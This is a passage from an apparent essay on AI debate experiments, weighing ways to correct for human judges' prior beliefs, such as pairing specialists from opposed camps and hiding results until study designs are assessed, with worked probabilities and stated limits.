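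To make this correction, researchers need to know how often the judge is right when the belief is true and when it is false. They can measure that only on questions with known answers, so Dai's objection to Irving applies here too. Judges who knew how the organiser would use their answers might also misreport their beliefs. The debate experiments recorded judges' initial opinions only to measure changes of mind, and none tested whether correcting for those opinions improves verdicts.

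An organiser can make a rougher correction without such measurements by pairing judges from opposed camps. Suppose one specialist believes theory A and the other rejects it. Whichever of them holds the true belief is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other is right 40 per cent of the time. Their average is 60 per cent, so training on both verdicts would favour the true answer. They would agree in 44 per cent of debates and be right in 73 per cent of those. The organiser would learn from their disagreements which questions need more work.

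Choosing specialists at random would seldom produce such a balance. In a field where four in five people lean the same way, a random panel of five has a 94 per cent chance of having a majority who lean that way. To get a balanced panel, the organiser has to ask specialists about their beliefs and select members accordingly.

Pairing has limits even in theory. If specialists with a false belief were right only 10 per cent of the time, the pair would average 45 per cent, and training would again favour the false answer. The organiser must also decide which camps to include. Making astrologers half of a panel on astrology would make it less accurate, since most psychologists are probably right on that question. Koehler and the team that studied liberal and less liberal referees recruited people with opposing views to measure bias, not to correct it, so pairing opposed specialists as debate judges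 is untested.

Pairing judges from opposing camps would not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for positive results. Hiding a study's results until both judges have assessed its design would keep that preference from affecting their assessment.
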